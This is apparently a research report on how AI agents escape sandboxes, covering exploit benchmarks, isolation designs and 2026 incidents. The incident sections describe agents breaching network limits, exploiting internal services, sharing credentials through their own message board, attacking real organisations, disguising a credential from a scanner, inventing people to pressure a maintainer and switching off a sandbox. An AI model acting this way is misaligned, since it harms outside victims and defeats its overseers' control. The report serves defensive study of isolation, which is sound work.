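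The difference between 98% on Firefox and 54% on V8 cannot be attributed to V8's heap sandbox alone, because the engines, the flaws and the instructions also differ.

Another of Anthropic's tests requires the model to find its own flaw in fully patched open-source software. Mythos 5.1 found at least a memory error in 78.7% of trials, slightly less often than Mythos 5 or Opus 5. But it took control of where the program jumped next on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. The three models are about equally good at finding a crash, while Mythos 5.1 is better at turning one into control of the program, which is the stage where exploit mitigations are supposed to help.

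### Operating systems and browsers

Benchmarks use known flaws, so they don't measure what a model can do against software as people actually run it. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so the company withheld their details, and outsiders could check only a small part of the evidence.

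In the same report, Mythos Preview could not write a remote exploit for the Linux kernel, as mentioned in the previous section. In January, Heelan had asked AI companies to publish results from this kind of test, with a large budget and a hard target, even if the model wrote no exploits.

The attacks that Anthropic described in October included remote code execution on Linux without any action by the user, so the earlier failure was not a lasting general limit on what models can do. Sandbox designers can no longer assume that models are unable to attack Linux remotely, though one success does not show that the flaws from April have become exploitable or that such attacks are now easy.

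A different experiment is more relevant to an agent that already runs code on a machine. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models 21 recent patches for the Windows kernel and asked them to attack machines without those patches. The flaws all let a user with few privileges gain more. The models had no source code, only the compiled files from before and after each patch, some automatically reconstructed code and Microsoft's short public notices.

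Mythos Preview crashed the kernel with 18 of the 21 flaws. With eight of them, it bypassed the kernel's mitigations and went from an ordinary account to full control of Windows Server 2025. The whole effort cost $15,700, or about $2,000 for each working exploit. Claude Opus 4.8 obtained several necessary pieces in some trials, including the location that KASLR is meant to hide, but never assembled a complete exploit.

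Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues suggest that ratings based on what human researchers can do may need to change.

They also recommend memory-safe programming languages and mitigations that remove whole classes of exploit, such as Microsoft's Control Flow Guard and hardware shadow stacks. Heelan's experiment does not contradict this advice, but it shows that a shadow stack can make return-oriented programming useless and still leave an agent another way to write a file.

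These abilities are also spreading beyond the companies that first developed them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that organisations must apply for access to Mythos and the public version has stronger cybersecurity safeguards. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026) reports that by October, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, and that its safeguards were easy to bypass.

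In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent releases of Firefox. The model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, it could build an attack that let a web page read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

### New flaws, new chains and new techniques

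People who disagree about whether AI exploits are "novel" may mean different things by the word. An exploit can use a previously unknown flaw. It can combine several flaws, or the steps for exploiting one flaw, in a way that nobody has tried. It can also use a new general technique for defeating a mitigation, as the first return-oriented programming exploits did against non-executable memory.

Models clearly find new flaws, including the QuickJS flaw and the many others on which Anthropic's April report is based. The evidence that they build new chains is almost as strong. Heelan notes that any exploit for a previously unknown flaw is new by definition. GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario was also new to Heelan, who found no written example of it but suspected that professional exploit writers already knew the method.

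There is much less evidence of new techniques. The QuickJS exploits used known weaknesses in the mitigations and known gaps in how people deploy them. Mythos Preview's techniques were also well understood. In September, Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1, "We have yet to see novel offensive capability." Its models had been finding new flaws and writing new exploit chains for months, so that statement fits the company's other results only if it refers to techniques.

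One ExploitBench case is harder to classify because the working exploit was new, but people had already considered the idea behind it. Public exploits for a V8 flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had privately discussed the same plan with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public description that the model could have copied.

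Until then, the plan's complexity had protected V8 from it, an example of what the previous section called friction. The improvement in reliability also matters for a sandbox, because an exploit that usually works on the first try gives a defender few failed attempts to notice.

For a defender, a new flaw means installing every available patch is not enough. A new chain means a set of layers may fail even though each has only known weaknesses. A new technique would be worse because it could weaken a mitigation on every machine that uses it.

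The tests are also poorly suited to detecting new techniques. Any route to the goal counts as success, so a model that can use a known gap doesn't need to invent anything. To test for inventiveness, testers would have to close the known gaps, give the model a large budget, and see whether it still got through. Even then, experts would have to judge whether the method was new. Heelan's uncertainty about GPT-5.2's solution shows how hard that can be, since much of what exploit writers know has never been published.

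## How have AI agents got out of sandboxes in tests and in real incidents?

In tests, the strongest AI models can escape from almost any container that has a known weakness. In the real incidents of 2026, agents mostly got out through the network. Some exploited a flaw in the sandbox or in a service it relied on. Others used an internet connection the operators thought was closed, and one sent a user's files out over a connection it was supposed to have.

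### Containers with known weaknesses

The main public test is SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues. It has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness in or around a container. Eight concern the settings and software used to run a single container, six concern the kernel, and four concern Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers. To succeed, the model has to read a file on the machine that hosts the container. That host is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still inside a second sandbox.

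Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and many attempts cost about a dollar. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, although the paper later gives 56% for Opus 4.5. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the two models performed about equally with either figure. Both did well on weaknesses that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour, such as a container with too many privileges. They succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty and never at the two hardest levels.

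A low score did not always mean low ability. GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5, escaped in only 27% of its attempts. It stopped before reaching the token limit in 92% of its failures, and in about 46% of all its attempts its output included something that resembled a refusal, typically a question about whether it had permission.

Marchand and colleagues soon tested newer models and raised the token limit to 100 million. The table compares the results. The success rates for the last four models are calculated from their number of failures, assuming that each model made all 90 attempts.

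| Model | Token limit | Successful attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% or 56% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 14 of 14 |

Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts, including the hard ones that had defeated GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The paper compares this 100% with Opus 4.5's average of 56%, which exaggerates the improvement because one success in five attempts is an easier standard than an average. Mythos Preview also had 40 times as many tokens. Even so, models released within about five months of each other went from solving no tasks at two difficulty levels to solving every one at least once.

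In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox crashed, usually because the model had tried a destructive exploit. The crashes in these longer runs typically came about a tenth of the way through the attempt, so there is no recorded case in which Mythos Preview worked up to its limit and found no way out. A crash helps a defender by cutting the agent off and attracting attention, but a defender who noticed every crash and then shut the model out for good would still have been too late in 84% of attempts.

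These rates apply to containers with an existing weakness. Every task uses a type of weakness with a published exploit, and the benchmark excludes zero-days, hypervisor flaws, attacks on processor hardware and attempts to persuade a human operator. UK AISI, which helped build the benchmark, says models reliably escape common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so".

### A hardened sandbox and a weakened one

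CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, describes a test of nine models against a sandbox that layered Landlock, Docker's network isolation and a seccomp filter. CoSAI cites no source for the test and gives no success rate, so its account is evidence that such a sandbox can fail but doesn't show how often.

Some of the models found, without any hint, that the filter did not cover the x32 convention for system calls, a mistake described earlier. They then reached outside websites through the sandbox's one permitted connection, which led to the service that runs the model. That service could also fetch web pages, but the sandbox's builders had assumed that the connection could carry only the model's own traffic.

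Newer models tried a wider range of standard attacks in the same test but did not find the x32 gap. CoSAI suggests that safety training may be suppressing this kind of discovery. It warns that such training varies between developers and can be undone by further training.

In another test that CoSAI recounts, from March 2026, the weakness was simpler, because the agent could turn off its own sandbox. Claude Code got around a ban on running a particular program, and when the sandbox blocked the new route, it switched the sandbox off.

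In November, Anthropic published rates for a sandbox that it had weakened on purpose. Pogorelec's article on Mythos 5.2 reports how often three models used credentials or files from outside that sandbox:

- Mythos 5: 39% of scenarios
- Claude Opus 5.5: 3.3%
- Mythos 5.2: 3.1%

Mythos 5.2 is better at finding bugs than earlier models, so the rate probably fell from 39% because it was less willing to cross the boundary, not less able to. However, it said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even a 3.1% rate would give about a 96% chance of at least one breach over 100 independent tasks like those in the test, though most ordinary sandboxes do not have planted weaknesses.

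Unplanned escapes in testing have continued. In its September report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that an outside testing partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### Flaws that agents exploited

During a hacking exercise in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model found that someone had left Docker's control channel open and used it to read protected files, according to Marchand and colleagues.

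#### The escape that testers requested

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes the best-known escape of early 2026 as a "requested sandbox escape" by an earlier version of the model. According to CoSAI, a simulated user told the model to break out of its container and get a message out. The sandbox relied on a network limit meant to allow contact with only a few chosen services. The model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, and a researcher learned of its success from an email.

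The model then posted details of its exploit on several public but obscure websites without being asked, apparently to prove that it had succeeded. Anthropic says that the sandbox was separate from the computers that hold the model itself, and that the model did not reach any internal company system.

#### The GitHub post

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that escaped its sandbox without being asked to. The model, which OpenAI had trained to work for long periods, was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which required submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but within an hour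 the model had found a flaw and submitted its results.

Earlier models had not found a way through the sandbox and had given up on submitting the result, which may be why the sandbox seemed adequate. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The leak was a useful training method, but if it had been a password or private data, closing the submission would not have undone the harm.

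In another task, the same model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough for such a model, because each action can look acceptable even when the sequence breaks a rule.

#### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities. The task was to write exploits for the benchmark's own targets. Instead, agents looked for the answers online and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them.

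According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test containers had no direct internet access, but some tasks required extra software. Agents could get it from JFrog's Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran on its own network that fetched software packages from the internet and kept copies. OpenAI trusted this arrangement because agents could install what they needed without contacting public sites. But Artifactory accepted requests from the agents and could also reach the internet, so a flaw in it could give them a way out. The agents found several flaws in Artifactory that its maintainers did not know about.

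On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machines hosting their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got through only by going via Artifactory, a route that was secure only if Artifactory had no exploitable flaw.

OpenAI had received warnings for two months:

- **8 May:** During training, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed.
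- **13 May:** Agents began to find notes that other agents had left in Artifactory. The notes grew into a message board.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network. Staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
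- **5 July:** After heavy agent traffic had made Artifactory unavailable, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and began blocking the flaws they knew about.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **8 July:** Agents were on the internet again.

The incident response managers did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Agents used it to share credentials, commands and results, so a discovery by one agent helped the others. Lohn's model of layered defences leaves out this kind of sharing, which the agents set up themselves.

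Task difficulty contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI accepts that some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to start exploring the sandbox.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

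On 19 July, agents also broke out of one of Artifactory's own containers. They adapted a published exploit for a recent Linux kernel flaw to the machine and gained full control of the host. This was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but it is the real event that most resembles SandboxEscapeBench, because it involved a container, a known kernel flaw and an unpatched host.

### Connections left open by mistake

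OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

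The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Both companies assumed the machines were isolated, but neither had checked. The models could reach the internet without breaking through anything, and they broke into the organisations by basic means, such as guessing weak passwords.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

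- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
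- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. Irregular had again left a test environment online by mistake, and a Meta model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* relays a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal systems. Irregular said the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

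### Permitted connections

Agents can also do harm through access they are supposed to have. In late July, UK AISI ran 122 attempts at a hacking exercise with internet access switched on, so that agents could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies ten runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

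The most serious case involved an open-source project. An agent submitted malicious code to it, then made up several people who urged the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. UK AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough.

No agent in these runs tried to break out of UK AISI's virtual machines, and the institute does not count the incident as an escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes this incident from the cases with Irregular, because the testers had deliberately granted internet access.

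The Claude Cowork leak, described earlier, also used a permitted connection. The user had given the agent ordinary work, but it followed instructions hidden in a file. A network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only that the data was going to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to reach, and not whose account would receive it. Anthropic has since concluded that approving a domain means approving everything an agent can do there.

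Anthropic had written that proxy itself. It reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have all been dependable across its products, and that its custom proxy was the part that failed. It concludes that the weakest layer is often the one a company builds itself. Three flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code support this conclusion, since each let code from a project folder run before the user had agreed to trust that folder.

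The Hugging Face incident complicates this lesson, because Artifactory is an established commercial product. Artifactory and Anthropic's proxy both stood between the sandbox and the internet and had to let some requests through, so safety depended on telling good requests from bad ones. A virtual machine with no network connection doesn't need this filtering.

In October, researchers at the company AIR reported a flaw in Vercel's sandbox that follows the same pattern. The sandbox contacts only approved servers, but an approved server can be made to contact an attacker's server and pass data on. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, according to Smalley, and Vercel told them it did not yet know how to fix it.

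### How long the operators took to notice

According to the earlier discussion of layering, detection is the best defence against a persistent attacker. In these incidents, though, detection usually came after the agent had reached an outside system.

| Incident | How the operators found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview escape | An email from the model | Not reported |
| GitHub post | The model's public submission, during monitored use | Short, but others had already copied the method |
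| Hugging Face | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | 11 days after agents regained internet access |
| Anthropic's three cases | A review of old transcripts | Up to three months |
| UK AISI | An alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from | Up to three days |
| Claude Cowork | A report from outside the company | Not reported |

On 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved on 20 July. In Anthropic's cases, the two affected organisations that the company managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

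UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert, so a quick response is possible. But the alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system designed to watch the agents. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, criticised OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for failing to monitor their tests in real time, and said she was "taken aback by how long it took them" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

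### Misconfiguration or new ability?

People disagree about whether these incidents show careless set-up or a new level of ability. Irregular said that the Meta case did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the model had conducted "an autonomous attack". Part of the disagreement is about the word "escape", which Irregular seems to reserve for breaking through a barrier. Under the broader definition, gaining access that the designers meant to deny, the model did escape, because its testers did not intend it to have internet access.

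Anthropic describes its own cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This explains well how the models got online, since a much weaker model could have used the same open connection, but it explains what they did next less fully. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, although in two of the four runs it concluded that the company must be part of the exercise.

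Evidence also suggests that false beliefs don't entirely explain the behaviour. UK AISI later replayed the scenario from its own incident and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October).

OpenAI's incidents are harder to attribute to set-up alone. The model in the NanoGPT contest found a flaw where earlier models had given up, and the Hugging Face attack relied on several zero-days. OpenAI considers that attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Still, the company's decisions made the attack easier. Many test runs shared one Artifactory credential, some tasks may have been impossible, and testing resumed two days after responders discovered a serious compromise.

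An agent that is able to attack its sandbox may not try to. OpenAI found that training had rewarded its research model for exploring systems it was not supposed to touch, and that the model did so more often as training went on. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and harness from OpenAI's ordinary products cut the rate at which models attacked the surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The models were as able as before, which suggests that much of the behaviour depended on how OpenAI had trained and instructed them.

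One way to tell whether misconfiguration or new ability explains an incident is to ask whether an older model could have got out of the same sandbox. An older model clearly could have in the Anthropic and Meta cases, and the Cowork leak required only an agent that could follow instructions and upload a file. OpenAI's comparison with earlier models suggests that an older model could not have made the GitHub post. The Hugging Face attack probably also required recent ability, given the number of new flaws involved. Misconfiguration therefore explains more of the incidents, but new ability was necessary for the most damaging one.

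The distinction may matter less as models improve, because a persistent agent checks more places than earlier models did and so is more likely to find a mistake in the sandbox. The SandboxEscapeBench results support this, since bad settings were the easiest weaknesses for models to exploit.

### How many incidents involved CFI, shadow stacks or seccomp?

Leaving out the sandbox tests, the o1 case from 2024 and the low-severity Mythos 5.1 incident, the cases above come to nine, with Anthropic's three counted separately:

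- In three, agents exploited flaws: the Mythos Preview escape, the GitHub post and the Hugging Face incident.
- In four, testers had left a connection open: Anthropic's three cases and Meta's.
- In two, agents misused access that they were supposed to have: the UK AISI incident and the Cowork leak.

None of the nine descriptions identifies control-flow integrity (CFI), a shadow stack or a seccomp filter as the layer that failed. In six of the incidents, the agents could reach the network without breaking through a boundary, so stronger exploit mitigations would not have contained them.

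It is less clear whether the three incidents with exploited flaws involved a mitigation bypass. The accounts of the Mythos Preview escape and the GitHub post do not specify what kind of flaw the model used, so either could have involved one. The Artifactory flaws that OpenAI describes were mistakes in how the program checked credentials and handled requests and packages, which CFI and shadow stacks are not designed to catch. At Hugging Face, agents used one memory error to read data, not to redirect a program. A mitigation is most likely to have mattered in the kernel exploit of 19 July, but OpenAI's account of it does not mention any.

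Seccomp doesn't appear in any of the nine incidents, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Anthropic found it dependable, but in CoSAI's test of nine models, some of the models found a gap in the seccomp filter.

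## Do virtual machines and user-space kernels hold better than containers?

Virtual machines and user-space kernels such as gVisor are harder to escape than ordinary containers, mainly because they keep the agent's code away from most of the host's kernel. They can still fail. In 2026, researchers published several ways to escape from a virtual machine to its host, and AI models helped find some of the flaws they exploit.

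### One kernel for every container

A program in a container sends its system calls to the same kernel that runs the host. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and Docker's default seccomp filter blocks only about 44 of them, because ordinary software needs most of the rest. The permitted calls run kernel code for file systems, networking and memory management. An agent that exploits a serious flaw in that code can take over the host and every other container on it.

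Containers have weak points besides the kernel. Marchand and colleagues cite a survey that catalogued more than 200 weaknesses across the container stack, from the hardware up to the software that manages groups of containers. AI models are finding more. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, which by 2 November included two Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user become root, and a flaw in runc, the program that starts many containers, through which a container image could write to the host's files.

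A flaw that gives a user root access does not automatically let them escape a container, since a seccomp filter may block the system calls the exploit needs. But such flaws are becoming cheap to exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined known kernel flaws into a working root exploit in under a day, for less than $2,000.

### A second kernel in user space

In gVisor, which Google released in 2018, the second kernel is an ordinary process named the Sentry. When a program in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it, using its own code for files, memory and networking. The Sentry sometimes makes system calls to the host, but a seccomp filter limits it to roughly 50 to 70 different ones.

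An agent therefore has to take over the Sentry first, then find a flaw in the host's kernel that it can reach through that short list. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents most memory corruption. It also shares little code with Linux, so the same bug is unlikely to be in both. That makes the two layers more independent than two checks inside one kernel.

The main drawback is speed. In *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long under gVisor as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took 216 times as long. This would hardly slow a program that mostly does arithmetic, but it might slow a coding agent, because compilers and package managers open many small files. If opening a file takes 5 microseconds in an ordinary container, opening 10,000 takes 0.05 seconds there and about 11 seconds under gVisor. gVisor's developers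 have since reworked its file handling, so the slowdown is probably smaller now. Some programs also fail under gVisor because the Sentry does not support every Linux system call.

### Large and small virtual machines

A program in a virtual machine makes its system calls to the guest's own kernel, and they never reach the host. The guest's code runs directly on the processor until it needs something outside the virtual machine, such as a disk. The processor then switches to the hypervisor.

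On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM, part of the host's kernel, manages the virtual processors and memory. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, wrote that almost every large cloud provider except Microsoft's Azure relied on KVM.

Monitors differ greatly in size. In their 2020 paper on Firecracker, Agache and colleagues at Amazon compared it with QEMU, a general-purpose monitor. QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and could imitate over 40 devices, including sound and video hardware. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, written in the memory-safe language Rust, and imitated only a few devices. Its virtual machines, known as microVMs, started in under 125 milliseconds, and each used less than 5 megabytes of memory beyond what its guest used.

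Firecracker is small, but its trusted computing base also includes KVM, the parts of the host's kernel that KVM uses, and the processor. A companion program, the jailer, confines Firecracker in case a guest takes it over. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), which calls the jailer "a second line of defense", reports a jailer flaw that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

| Design | Host code within the agent's reach | What else has to work correctly | Speed | Compatibility |
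|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Most of the kernel's system calls | The container software and its settings | Close to normal | Almost all Linux software |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then 50 to 70 system calls | The code that intercepts system calls | Slow for system calls and files | Most Linux software |
| Firecracker microVM | KVM and a few imitated devices | The processor's virtualisation features | Near normal for computation; starts in a fraction of a second | Linux software; poor support for special hardware |
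| Full virtual machine with QEMU | KVM and any devices the operator enables | The processor's virtualisation features | Near normal for computation; usually slower to start | Almost any operating system |

Developers can keep using containers and still get a separate kernel with Kata Containers, which starts each container, or small group of containers, inside its own virtual machine. Janet Kuo told Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure, that agents need this kind of sandbox if they run generated code or shell commands, while agents that only summarise text may be fine in standard containers.

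### Official advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several of that summer's incidents. The agency warned that agents could discover flaws in the controls around them, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). It will later replace the advice with formal guidance.

Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a four-level scale for isolating the computer an agent uses. The scale ranges from running the agent alongside other work with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. The NCSC also recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that operators have configured them correctly. For particularly risky work, it prefers a disconnected environment with the necessary tools already downloaded.

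NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises developers to use virtualisation so that the sandbox has a different kernel from the host.

### Flaws in the monitor

Rust and similar languages prevent most memory corruption, but a monitor written in one still needs some code outside the language's safety rules to handle the guest's raw memory. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in code of this kind, in a monitor that companies use in production. The flaw let a malicious guest write outside the intended area of the monitor's memory on the host. The model could easily crash the monitor but could not build a working escape.

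Anthropic withheld the monitor's name because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw, and the post still did not name it in July. The monitor may have been Firecracker. On the day Anthropic published the post, AWS disclosed a Firecracker flaw of the same kind in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. Anthropic's ledger also lists the Firecracker flaw, but not which Claude model found it.

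The Firecracker flaw let an attacker run code on the host only under special conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The attacker also needed root inside the guest, but many agents have that. AWS said none of its own services were affected. The flaw was in Firecracker's support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. The original version lacked this support, and newer versions offer it as an option. Operators who had turned it on could install a fixed version or turn it off, though turning it off would reduce speed somewhat.

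AI-assisted researchers got further with QEMU. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how researchers gave Claude a handful of prompts and got a working escape from UTM, a Mac application that runs virtual machines with QEMU. The escape exploited flaws in an emulated graphics device and let an ordinary program in the guest, running without root, open the calculator on the host.

In May 2026, *QEMU CXL Memory Corruption Vulnerability ("QEMUtiny")* (Sheffield, 2026) relayed the disclosure of two more QEMU bugs. An automated tool called V12 had found them in an imitated device for CXL, a technology for adding memory to servers. An agent that runs tests and edits files needs neither CXL nor a graphics card, and Firecracker imitates neither device. In both cases, a smaller monitor that left out the device would have avoided the flaws.

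### Flaws in KVM

A smaller monitor protects less against flaws in KVM than against flaws in the monitor itself, because Firecracker and QEMU both run on KVM. In 2021, Wilhelm described an escape through KVM's code for AMD processors. As far as he knew, his was the first public account of a KVM escape that did not depend on a flaw in a program such as QEMU. Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, disclosed three more KVM escapes in 2026.

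One of them, Januscape, works on both Intel and AMD processors and can give a guest root access to the host. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* reports Kim's claim that the exploit won in kvmCTF, a Google programme that invites researchers to attack a KVM machine in a laboratory. The payment shows that Google considers such flaws valuable, but not how much work the exploit took, since Google sets its rewards in advance.

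Januscape also threatens machines where no agent runs in a virtual machine. Some Linux distributions let every user open KVM's control file, which allows an ordinary user to exploit the flaw and become root. Installing a hypervisor can therefore expose more attack surface to other programs on the host, much as enabling user namespaces does.

Kim's other two escapes show that settings can help even when the flaw is in KVM. ITScape affects Arm processors and uses a flaw in KVM's imitation of an interrupt controller, the component that signals a processor when a device needs attention. Nanos reports in *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* that a seccomp filter in urunc, a container tool from Nanos's company, blocked the attack by preventing the creation of that virtual component. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the principle is sound because a guest cannot exploit a component that does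 not exist.

The remaining escape, Zapscape, is also Kim's work, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape*. Its public demonstration uses nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM Flaw Could Let Privileged L1 Guest Code Escape* says the demonstration created a file on the host with root permissions. Most coding agents don't need nested virtualisation, so an operator can usually turn it off.

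### A connected virtual machine

An agent may not have to defeat the hypervisor if the operator has connected the virtual machine to something valuable. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reported SharedRoot, an attack by researchers at Accomplish AI. They used a Linux kernel flaw to become root inside the virtual machine that Cowork runs on a Mac, and could then read files across the Mac, including keys for cloud services.

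The Mac runs macOS, so the Linux flaw must have been in the guest. Controlling a guest's kernel does not normally give access to the host's files, so the virtual machine presumably had some connection to those files that only its root user could exploit. A Firecracker microVM with the same connection would have had the same weakness.

### Shared processors

Even a flawless hypervisor leaves guests sharing a processor, which can leak data between them. Like the PACMAN attack described earlier, Spectre, a family of weaknesses disclosed in January 2018, relies on work that a processor starts early and then discards. The discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and another program can sometimes infer that data by timing its own operations. In a side-channel attack like this, the attacker learns a secret from a side effect of the computer's work,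 without permission to read the secret.

Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2025 that a Spectre attack could still cross the boundary of a virtual machine. Their attack, VMScape, let a guest read the memory of the QEMU process on its host at about 32 bytes a second on one AMD processor. At that rate, a 32-byte encryption key takes one second to read if the attacker knows where it is, while a gigabyte takes about a year. Side channels like this one therefore threaten small secrets such as passwords and keys more than large collections of files, and they do not by themselves let the attacker run commands on the host.

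Operators can install fixes, clear shared state when the processor switches between guests, and stop two guests from using the same processor core at once. All of these can slow the machine down. A dedicated machine has no other customers whose secrets could leak, but the operator still has to keep valuable credentials off the host. Dedicated hardware also makes a hypervisor escape less useful, since the agent reaches a computer with little else on it.

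Using a dedicated machine for each agent is expensive because it gives up sharing, and Firecracker was designed to run thousands of microVMs on a single server. A dedicated machine also doesn't restrict network access, so the agents in the Hugging Face incident could still have reached the internet from one with the same connection.

### Automated search against a small interface

A smaller interface helps most if it leaves the agent with no flaw to find. Suppose exploitable flaws are scattered at random, with an average of *ρ* per line, and the agent can reach *S* lines of host code. The chance that none of those lines contains a flaw is then

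P(no flaw) = *e*^(−*ρS*)

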